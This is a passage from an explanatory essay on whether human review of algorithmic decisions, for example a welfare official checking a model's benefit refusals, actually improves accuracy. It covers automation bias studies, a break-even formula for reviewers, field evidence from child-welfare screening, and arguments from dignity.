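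Inattention explains errors of omission well. The official doesn't open the payslip because nothing on the screen prompts her to. Inattention can also cause an error of commission if she doesn't look at the letter, but she can make the same error by reading the letter and giving it too little weight. A better screen might help if she never saw the letter, but if she dismissed it because she thought the model was more reliable, she would need to understand the model better.

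### Officials and stereotypes

Most of this research concerns aviation and medicine. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether similar results hold for public-sector decisions. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

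Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, and a second experiment produced the same result. Participants were not significantly more likely to follow a prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. People might still follow bad advice from both. If so, a claimant could be wrongly refused either way, and replacing the model with a human adviser would probably not solve the problem.

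The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype *selective adherence*. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

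Selective adherence can make a fair model produce unfair results. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 100 claimants from the majority and 100 from a minority. The official reviewing these recommendations corrects 40 of the majority refusals but only 20 of the minority ones, so 60 majority claimants and 80 minority claimants are still wrongly refused. Her overall correction rate of 30% doesn't show this difference, so an agency would have to compare her corrections by group to see it.

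It is less clear that officials behave this way. In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that civil servants were less prone to selective adherence even before the scandal.

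For *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about how they use algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement. Less often they ignored it, and they rarely deferred to it. The interviews are useful evidence of how officials think about their work, but weaker evidence of what they do. The pilots who shut down an engine because of one message also believed that one message was not enough reason to do so. In another experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. An official may similarly report, in good faith, that she checked the file when she only expected it to support the refusal.

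### Recent experiments with doctors

Medical experiments tend to use professionals and realistic cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

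These effects are very large, but they come from comparing right suggestions with wrong ones, with no group that worked unaided. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how much the right suggestions helped. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which would be a high error rate for a real product.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the bias differently and got a much lower figure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The researchers counted how often the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold, which happened in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the expert corrected a mistake, and in 38 the expert abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice.

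The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so wrong advice could not have changed a correct judgement. Where it could have, the rate must have been higher than 7%. For the same reason, the 7% figure can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results.

A further concern is that language models may worsen automation bias because they give advice in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible, but notes that the studies it covers did not test it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Such a study can show that the bias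 persists with language models, but it can't show that fluency causes the bias unless it compares fluent advice with plain advice.

A trial with real patients provides contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The evidence is less compelling if the chatbot was usually right, because a physician who copied a correct diagnosis would write much the same thing as one who worked it out herself. Detecting automation bias would require looking at the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

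The results of these studies also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. This is a good reason not to assume that every official accepts automated decisions without scrutiny, but Dratsch's radiologists were also experts, and wrong suggestions misled them badly.

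### What makes the bias more or less likely

**Workload.** Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to doing several tasks at once. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. In the tumour-cell experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. This result is tentative because the researchers had too little data left for a full statistical test.

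The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. These findings suggest that an official is less likely to correct a wrong refusal if her agency's software lets her confirm it with one click but requires her to fill in a form to override it.

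**Reliability.** A more accurate model makes fewer errors but also gives the official less reason to look for them. An official who reviews 40 files an hour will meet an error about every 75 minutes if the model is wrong in one case out of 50. If it is wrong in one case out of 1,000, she will meet one about every 25 hours, which is more than three working days. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that systems which gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that when these systems later gave wrong guidance, people had become worse at noticing even obvious errors.

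Some studies have found that people check automated advice more when they have to answer for their decisions. Yet when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. In Skitka's student experiment, those who thought the computer had taken over responsibility tended to make more errors. These are correlations, so careful people may just be more likely to feel responsible. Still, they give reason to doubt that putting an official's name on a refusal letter will be enough to make her open the file.

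**Expertise.** When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists read 20% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced read 46%, so experience helped, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time. An experienced welfare official probably knows that payroll registers go out of date, but that knowledge only helps if something prompts her to use it in the particular case.

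### Countermeasures and what they cost

The official could decide the claim before she sees the model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, as do other designs that force people to think before they accept advice. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had all made their own estimates first, and wrong advice still changed 38 correct judgements. The main drawback is that the official has to work through every file as if there were no model, which takes time. But the agency gets a record of what she thought before and after she saw the recommendation, which is much better evidence of her involvement than an override rate.

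*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the screen shows that the model found a wage from a named employer, dated two months ago, the official can compare this with the letter. If it shows instead that "income stability" contributed 0.31 to the score, she has nothing to check, and the number may make a wrong refusal look well founded. Spatola adds that people need a reason to scrutinise the output. An official with forty files an hour might not read even a good explanation.

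Skitka tested warnings and training in a second flight experiment with 144 students. Some students learned that they could check the computer's instructions, some that they must, and some learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students may check instructions | 3.84 |
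| Students must check instructions | 3.31 |
| Students learn about automation bias and must check | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about automation bias made a significant difference, and students who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The word "Verify" had no detectable effect. None of the training reduced the number of events students missed when the computer was silent. These results support Laux and Ruschemeier's fear that a message on the screen would be a poor way to comply with the AI Act. A proper course looks more promising, but an agency would need other measures against these errors of omission. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey are also pessimistic about how much training can achieve.

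The same experiment tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. This should worry anyone who relies on a second official to catch the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't directly test the AI Act's rule that two people must *separately* verify a biometric match. Only the student acting as pilot pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot watched the instruments and did multiplication problems.

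The agency could also have the official decide some cases without the model's help. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes evidence that periodically returning control to the operator reduces complacency. The agency could, for example, withhold the model's recommendation in every tenth file. These files would take longer, and the official would lose the model's help when it was right. But she would keep her skills, which was Bainbridge's concern, and the agency could compare her decisions with and without the model.

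An agency could also plant errors. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, and the agency adds 30 invented claims with wrong recommendations. The official now meets an error about once in 20 files instead of once in 50, so checking is worthwhile more often, and the agency can count how many of the 30 she catches. At 90 seconds each, the invented claims take 45 minutes to review. A more serious drawback is that she may come to think the model is worse than it is and start overturning correct refusals. The invented claims must also be hard to recognise, or the agency will only learn how well she spots invented claims.

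### When following the model is a mistake

An official who follows a wrong recommendation may or may not have shown automation bias, depending on what else she could have known. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 refusals and 20 of them are wrong. Most of those 20 claimants have sent a letter that contradicts the payroll register, but so have a few people who do have a job.

| | Letter in the file | No letter | Total |
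|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Recommendation is right | 10 | 970 | 980 |

The model is wrong in only 2 of the 972 cases without a letter, so it is sensible to follow it in those cases. It is wrong in 18 of the 28 cases with a letter, where the official should at least make further enquiries. An official who reads every file and wrongly refuses the two claimants without letters has made two errors but shown no bias. An official who never opens the attachments wrongly refuses all 20, and automation bias could account for at most 18 of those errors.

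Researchers using a flight simulator know exactly which information was on the screen and that it was accurate, but in an agency it is often debatable whether information was "available" to the official. A letter she could open with one click surely was. If the letter is in a system she can't open, she has nothing to compare with the score, and the agency's design is at fault. The case is harder to judge if she could have found the truth with a telephone call but had only 90 seconds for the file.

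How an agency should address its errors also depends on what the official could have known. Training, more time and a better screen could help the 18 claimants who sent letters, but not the other two, who need a more up-to-date payroll register or an official who asks them for more information.

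## Whether human review makes decisions better

An official who opens every attachment and compares it with the payroll register is unlikely to suffer from automation bias. She could still make the agency's decisions worse by overturning more correct refusals than wrong ones. On one view of oversight, her review is worth requiring only if it leads to better decisions than the model would have made alone.

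The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) comes close to building this view into its definitions. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable.

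These are not legal definitions. The legal test in the EU guidelines on the GDPR concerns the reviewer's authority, competence and use of the relevant data, most of which an inspector can check by watching the official work. Under the EDPS definition, the inspector would also have to know whether the decisions improved. An official who carefully reviews the output of a perfect model would pass the legal test but fail the EDPS one, because she has nothing to improve.

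The EDPS says it is misleading to assume that people and machines inherently work better together. It warns that people may rely too heavily on a system they don't understand or hesitate to override it when it is wrong.

### Three comparisons

An agency's conclusion about whether review improves decisions can reverse depending on what it compares the reviewed decisions with. It could use the model's decisions without an official, the officials' decisions without a model, or whichever of these is better.

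*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants saw an AI system's prediction and then made the final decision. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and another was to classify pictures of birds.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
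| Bird pictures | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel task, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI system alone was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. Combining them was therefore better than relying on people alone but worse than relying on the AI system alone. On the bird task, people and AI together did better than either did alone.

If an agency would otherwise let a model decide alone, a law requiring officials to review the model's recommendations changes decision quality by the difference between the reviewed model and the model alone. Some agencies would not use the model without official review, perhaps because another law forbids full automation. For them, the useful comparison is with officials deciding alone. An agency free to choose any arrangement can compare the reviewed model with either the officials or the model alone, whichever is better. If the reviewed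 model does worse, accuracy gives the agency a reason to use the better one alone.

Supporters and critics of oversight can therefore both cite the hotel experiment. Supporters are right that people and AI together did better than people alone, but this is a reason to give people the AI system, not to have them check it.

### The condition for a yes-or-no decision

When a claim can only be granted or refused, overturning an output corrects it if it was wrong and creates an error if it was right. Review therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if reviewers overturn more wrong outputs than right ones.

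Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *c* be the share of wrong outputs that the official corrects, and *o* the share of right outputs that she spoils by overturning them. After her review, the share of correct decisions is

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting the model's own accuracy, *a*, gives the change that she makes:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ao*.

The first term is the errors she corrects and the second is the errors she adds. Her review improves accuracy only if the first is larger, which means that

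*c*/*o* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

(If the official never overturns a correct output, *o* is zero and every correction is a gain.) The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, which is nine for a model that is 90% accurate. To increase that model's accuracy, the official must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one.

Suppose such a model handles 10,000 claims and gets 9,000 right and 1,000 wrong. If an official corrects 40% of the wrong outputs and spoils 5% of the right ones, she removes 400 errors and adds 450, leaving 50 more than the model made alone. The table also shows what happens if she spoils fewer of the right outputs, and if the agency then buys a better model.

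| Model's accuracy | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 400 | 450 | 89.5% |
| 90% | 40% | 2% | 400 | 180 | 92.2% |
| 99% | 40% | 2% | 40 | 198 | 97.4% |

If she spoils 2% of the right outputs instead of 5%, accuracy after review is 2.7 points higher, which puts it 2.2 points above the model's own accuracy. But if she reviews a model that is 99% accurate with the same skill, she adds almost five times as many errors as she corrects. To break even with that model while correcting 40% of its errors, she could spoil only about one right output in 250.

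Her skill might change. She may overturn fewer outputs once she learns that the model is better, which would reduce both *c* and *o*. The remaining errors may also be harder to see.

Another reason to distrust the override rate is that it is the *sum* of the formula's two terms, while the change in accuracy is the *difference* between them. In the table's first row, the official overrides 850 outputs and makes the decisions worse, but in the second she overrides 580 and makes them better. An agency that took frequent overrides as a sign of careful review would prefer the review in the first row.

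In the experiments with hotel reviews and birds, the AI system was right 73% of the time on both tasks. To keep accuracy from falling, participants had to be about 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong prediction as a right one. They fell short of that ratio with the hotel reviews, but accuracy on the birds rose by 17 points. Since the system was wrong in only 27% of cases, participants must have corrected at least 63% of its errors on the birds, even if they overturned no correct predictions.

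### When one kind of error costs more

Accuracy gives every error equal weight, but a government may consider a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are all recommended refusals, and a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment. The official who corrects 400 outputs and spoils 450 prevents 400 wrongful refusals and causes 450 wrongful payments. If each wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, she prevents 1,200 units and causes 450. Her review is well worth having even though it lowers accuracy, and it would do more good than harm as long as a wrongful refusal was at least 13% worse than a wrongful payment.

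If the outputs are all recommended approvals, the same figures lead to the opposite conclusion. The reviewer stops 400 wrongful payments but refuses 450 people who are entitled to the money, for a gain of 400 and a loss of 1,350. An agency that cares most about wrongful refusals therefore has good reason to have officials review only refusals, as the European Commission suggested for bank loans in the 1990s.

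Whether review helps also depends on which files the official sees. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should pass a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims contain such a conflict and the model is only 60% accurate on them. If the official corrects 40% of the wrong outputs and spoils 5% of the right ones, she corrects 160 errors and adds 30. With the same skill, she made the decisions worse when she reviewed every claim. Selective review only works if the system can detect the doubtful cases, and a conflict that appears only in an unprocessed letter wouldn't trigger a review.

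### What the average experiment shows

The conclusion depends on how good real reviewers are. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system performed alone, and the two performed together.

To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a standardised difference of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

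| People and AI together, compared with | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The last row is the most relevant to oversight laws. It shows that where AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. This row applies to an agency that adopts a model because it makes fewer errors than its officials. The row above applies to an agency that adopts a model less accurate than its officials to save money. That agency should expect its officials to improve on the model by a lot.

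Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI system are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They can tell the system's wrong outputs from its right ones, so in the formula *c* is high and *o* is low. Someone who is worse than the system at spotting fake reviews probably can't tell which of its predictions are wrong either.

Results varied widely around the average. In the comparison with the better of the two, chance differences between samples of participants account for only about 2% of the variation. Most of the rest comes from real differences between the experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any single agency. There are also signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which people did better with AI than without it, so the figure of +0.64 may be too high.

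Most of the experiments also used a single measure, such as overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including people may still make sense if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI system does better on average. The same reasoning applies to the example with wrongful refusals.

### Two experiments on reviewers

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested directly whether people improve the recommendations they receive. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how well American high school students had done on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each high school student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average.

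The researchers assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept a model's recommendations and 184 to a group that could adjust them. The first group chose to use the model 66% of the time, and the second group's rate was 7 percentage points higher. People were therefore more willing to use the model if they could change its output.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but their changes did not help. Predictions missed the student's true result by an average of 17.4 percentiles in the group that had to accept the recommendations and by 18.0 in the group that could change them. The difference is statistically significant but so small that few people would choose between two systems because of it.

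The participants were also slightly less likely to change the worst recommendations, those off by 26 percentiles or more, than the others (60% compared with 64%). When they changed one of the worst, they also changed it by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

This conclusion is a little harsh. The participants saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile happened to be brilliant at maths, the model would be badly wrong, but nothing on the screen would show it. A welfare official who finds the employer's letter has information that the model lacks. The experiment is good evidence that people don't improve a prediction just by thinking about the same data again, but it is much weaker evidence about officials who have a fuller file.

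In the preprint *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, Dores-Cruz and colleagues studied decisions more like the welfare agency's. In three experiments, 5,798 participants reviewed an algorithm's decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants, making 20 decisions each.

Review did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes seemed to make decisions worse. Reviewers' error rates fell when the researchers rewarded accuracy or gave clearer instructions, but they remained higher than those of the algorithm alone. Both changes cost little, so an agency that must keep reviewers has good reason to try them.

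The participants' political preferences affected which kinds of errors they made, which matters even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose two officials each make 60 errors in 1,000 cases. One wrongly refuses 45 immigrants and wrongly pays 15 people, while the other wrongly refuses 15 immigrants and wrongly pays 45 people. They are equally accurate, but an immigrant is three times as likely to be wrongly refused by the first official. A model also makes errors, and may well discriminate, but it at least gives identical files the same result.

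People can also do worse with a machine than without it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, which gave its support either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements. If an agency finds that its reviewed decisions are no better than the model's, it can't assume that its officials would have made the same mistakes alone.

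### The child-welfare hotline

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a working hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimates a child's risk from administrative records and displays a score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases.

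A fault in the tool made some database queries wrongly return zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have displayed, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault gave the researchers a rare opportunity, because it would have been unethical to show staff false scores on purpose in such cases.

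Staff did not simply follow the score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They seem to have noticed that something was missing. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others, which suggests the staff had been right.

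Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged as highest-risk, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a flag when it was mistaken, but they still followed most mistaken flags.

The corrected score is not a full test of whether staff were right to reject a flag, because it covers only one of the things they must consider. If the caller describes a minor misunderstanding, it may be right not to investigate even though the family's records correctly produce a high score. Some of the overrides that look like spoiled outputs were therefore probably good decisions. Putting these figures into the formula would ignore this by treating the corrected score as the right answer. On that assumption, staff rejected 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, so they were only about 1.3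 times as likely to reject a mistaken flag as any flag. With a ratio that low, their review would make the flags more accurate only if nearly half of the flags were mistaken.

The researchers think it helped that staff had heard the call and could look up the original records, which often contained the correct information when the tool had used a zero. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. The welfare official in the example is in a similar position if she can open the employer's letter and remembers how to assess a claim by herself. An official who has only worked with the model may do worse.

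A database fault is also an unusually favourable test for reviewers, because when the tool wrongly shows no history for a family, staff can see a long one in the records on the next screen. When the tool makes an ordinary error because a family's future is hard to predict, staff may have nothing to compare the score with.

### Field research in 2025

*Better Together?* (2025), a more recent field experiment, measured what happened to the children. Some child protection workers had access to a risk score, also from 1 to 20, and others didn't. When workers had the score, children later had fewer hospital stays for conditions commonly associated with maltreatment. Workers investigated the same share of reports overall with or without the score, so those who had it apparently chose better which families to investigate. Differences in harm between groups of children, for example by race or family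 income, fell by about half.

These results are more persuasive than a laboratory test because the workers were professionals, the families were real, and a hospital stay is a serious outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the score. *Better Together?* presents the results as evidence that human oversight of algorithms can make decisions both more efficient and fairer. But the fall in hospital stays comes from comparing workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it is strong evidence for giving workers an algorithm. It can't show on its own whether the workers improved on the algorithm, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened if the families had been chosen by score alone.

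The Allegheny figures have the same limit because they show an improvement only over staff working alone. After the county introduced its tool, social workers opened a case following 21% of investigations, up from 18%, and fewer investigations ended without any services for the family.

Researchers studying consumer lending have written more about what reviewers do than about how often they are right. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) combined interviews, roundtable discussions and a detailed model of the lending process, and they propose that one human role in automated lending is to handle special cases. A freelancer who has just returned from two years abroad might be such a case, because her records contain very little that a scoring model can use.

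Züger and colleagues also show that a good decision is hard to define. For a lender, it must at least be profitable and lawful and belong to a process with few defaults. Other standards, such as non-discrimination, may matter too. A reviewer who approves the freelancer might meet one of these standards but fail another.

Lenders also have trouble judging both reviewers and the formula, because they find out whether a customer repays only if they grant the loan. A lender can therefore discover that a reviewer was wrong to overturn a refusal, but not that she was wrong to confirm one, which makes a cautious reviewer look more accurate than she is. A welfare agency has the opposite problem, because people complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly paid.

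### From the laboratory to the office

The laboratory and field results conflict less than they seem to. In both, people and algorithms together usually do better than people alone. In experiments where the algorithm outperformed people, adding people made the results worse. The field studies provide little evidence on how the combination compares with the algorithm alone, and a legal duty to review depends on that comparison.

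Laboratory experiments may still make reviewers look worse than they are. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had a chance to learn. In a typical study, participants had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

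Compared with the better of people or AI alone, the standardised difference in performance for people working with AI was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though either true value could be zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its output, with estimates of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that people can only learn which explanations to trust if they find out which recommendations were right. But as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

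If feedback does help, reviewers in offices may not do better than those in laboratories. The welfare official sees thousands of files, but the agency rarely tells her which of her decisions were wrong. Successful complaints come months later and may go to another department. Sele and Chugunova left feedback out of their experiment because reviewers often don't get any at work. An agency could provide it, for example by telling officials the correct answer after each planted error. It would then have some reason to expect better results than the average experiment.

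The other large difference between experiments and real offices is the information people have. In experiments, people usually get the same data as the model or less, because that is the easiest design. In an office, they may have more. The official has the letter and can telephone the employer, and the hotline staff had heard the call. The experiments probably underestimate reviewers who have good information that the model lacks, and may overestimate those who see only a score, because Sele and Chugunova's participants at least had the nine facts.

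Officials also work under pressures that experiments leave out, such as a target of forty files an hour. *How context matters* notes that earlier research on whether welfare staff can oversee automated systems focused on cognitive limitations. But an official without those limitations would still miss a letter in the file if she had no time to open it.

### Older systems and current ones

Most of this evidence concerns systems that are several years old. The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis appeared before July 2023, and Allegheny County's tool dates from 2016. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Under the formula, the ratio that a reviewer must beat rises from 9 to 19 when a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and to 99 when accuracy reaches 99%. Unless reviewers improve as well, they will make decisions worse on average in more and more tasks.

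Most recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure uses only 171 of the results, because most researchers hadn't measured how well the AI did by itself.

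These figures are best treated as provisional. AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, and the research team checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Removing unusual experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the systems it covers are probably no longer current. Still, the result closely resembles that of the earlier analysis, which shares almost no studies with this one, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to older technology.

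Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a task. *AutoAnalysis* treats this as a hypothesis to test in new experiments, but it fits the example in which the official reviews only the claims with conflicting records.

Many agencies also haven't adopted newer AI. They use simple statistical models or fixed rules, and a model trained on past claims five years ago stays the same until someone replaces it. The older studies are still the right ones to consult for these systems.

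A better model won't necessarily fix the woman's claim either, because it may rely on the same outdated payroll register. An official with the letter can correct such errors however good the model is. But if the agency bought a system that could read letters, the official would lose her main advantage over the model. Her review would then help only if she could learn something that wasn't in the file, perhaps by calling the employer.

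Because so much depends on the particular office, an agency that wants to know whether its officials improve decisions has to measure *c* and *o* itself, for example by having other officials re-decide a random sample of files. Measuring *c* gets harder as the model gets more accurate. If the model is 99% accurate, a sample of 1,000 files will contain only about ten errors, and whether the official catches three or six of them may be luck.

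The agency may not need to know how many of the ten errors the official corrects. The same sample contains 990 right outputs, and if she changed 20 of them to wrong decisions, her review made the decisions less accurate even if she corrected all ten errors. But if the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, correcting ten wrongful refusals would outweigh making 20 wrongful payments, so the agency would have to find out how many of the ten she corrects.

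## Reasons for oversight that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose the agency's sample shows that its officials correct 10 of the model's errors and add 20 of their own. The agency might still keep the officials for reasons that do not depend on how many decisions are right. It could argue that a person deserves to be judged by another person, that someone should listen to her, that humans should exercise public power, or that somebody must be accountable for a refusal.

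Two imagined cases help to test these reasons. In the first, the agency has a machine that reads every attachment and always reaches the decision that the benefits act requires, and no official looks at any claim. If a reason for oversight still counts against this arrangement, it does not depend on accuracy.

In the second case, the agency still has its old model, which refuses the woman's claim because of the payroll register. A courteous official then invites her in, listens for half an hour, reads the employer's letter and agrees that it is genuine. But the software doesn't let the official change the result, so the refusal stands. If this meeting satisfies a reason for oversight, that reason requires only that a human be present.

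### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a person can influence a decision from whether a person appears to. By influence they mean some meaningful discretion in particular cases, even if only the power to move a case up the queue. Designing the software doesn't count. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

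| | A person can influence the case | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | *Manifest humanity*: a judge hears a dispute | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk has no power to make exceptions |
| **Nobody appears to** | *Faux automation*: remote workers steer a delivery robot that seems to drive itself | *Full automation*: a lottery picks the winners |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of the same thing, such as the shutter sound on a phone that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who won't register a car because the owner's insurance card is digital and the rules require paper. The owner sees a person and assumes a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to override the rules.

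The perfect machine is a case of full automation, while the courteous official is one of skeuomorphic humanity, at least until she admits that she can't change anything. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call skeuomorphic humanity a bait-and-switch, because the official's presence calms people without giving them any recourse. They also see a problem for democracy, since citizens who think that officials decide benefit claims can't properly debate whether they want machines to do it.

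### Respect for the person judged

The argument from respect has roughly these steps:

1. An institution that makes an important decision about someone owes her respect as well as a correct result.
2. Respect requires that whoever judges her can understand what the decision means for her life.
3. A machine can't understand this.
4. So a person should make the decision, or at least be able to change it.

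The second step is the most controversial. Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend a related idea in another article, where they argue on grounds of equality that the roles of decision-maker and affected person should be reversible, and that this matters whatever the outcome. An official, unlike a model, might one day lose her job and have to claim income support.

Huq (2020), an American law professor, doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that dignity can support such a right. He notes that a 2011 survey found five different uses of the word "dignity" in Supreme Court opinions alone, so anyone who relies on it must explain what it requires. He also questions whether a human decision-maker shows people more respect. In a mass system such as welfare, a claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger, who judges her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might find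 an impersonal machine less humiliating.

This is a good objection to making everyone face an official, but it is weaker against letting claimants choose, because those who prefer the machine could keep it. It also doesn't answer the argument about reversible roles, which concerns who may judge, not how the claimant feels. But that argument seems to rule out too much. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that people may prefer a lottery for some very serious decisions, because then nobody judges who deserves what. A lottery can't swap places with the losers any more than a machine can, yet using one doesn't obviously disrespect them.

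If decisions must be made by someone who could be in the claimant's position, then using even an error-free machine wrongs every claimant, including those who are paid. But using such a machine may treat claimants with more dignity than a human decision would, if Huq is right.

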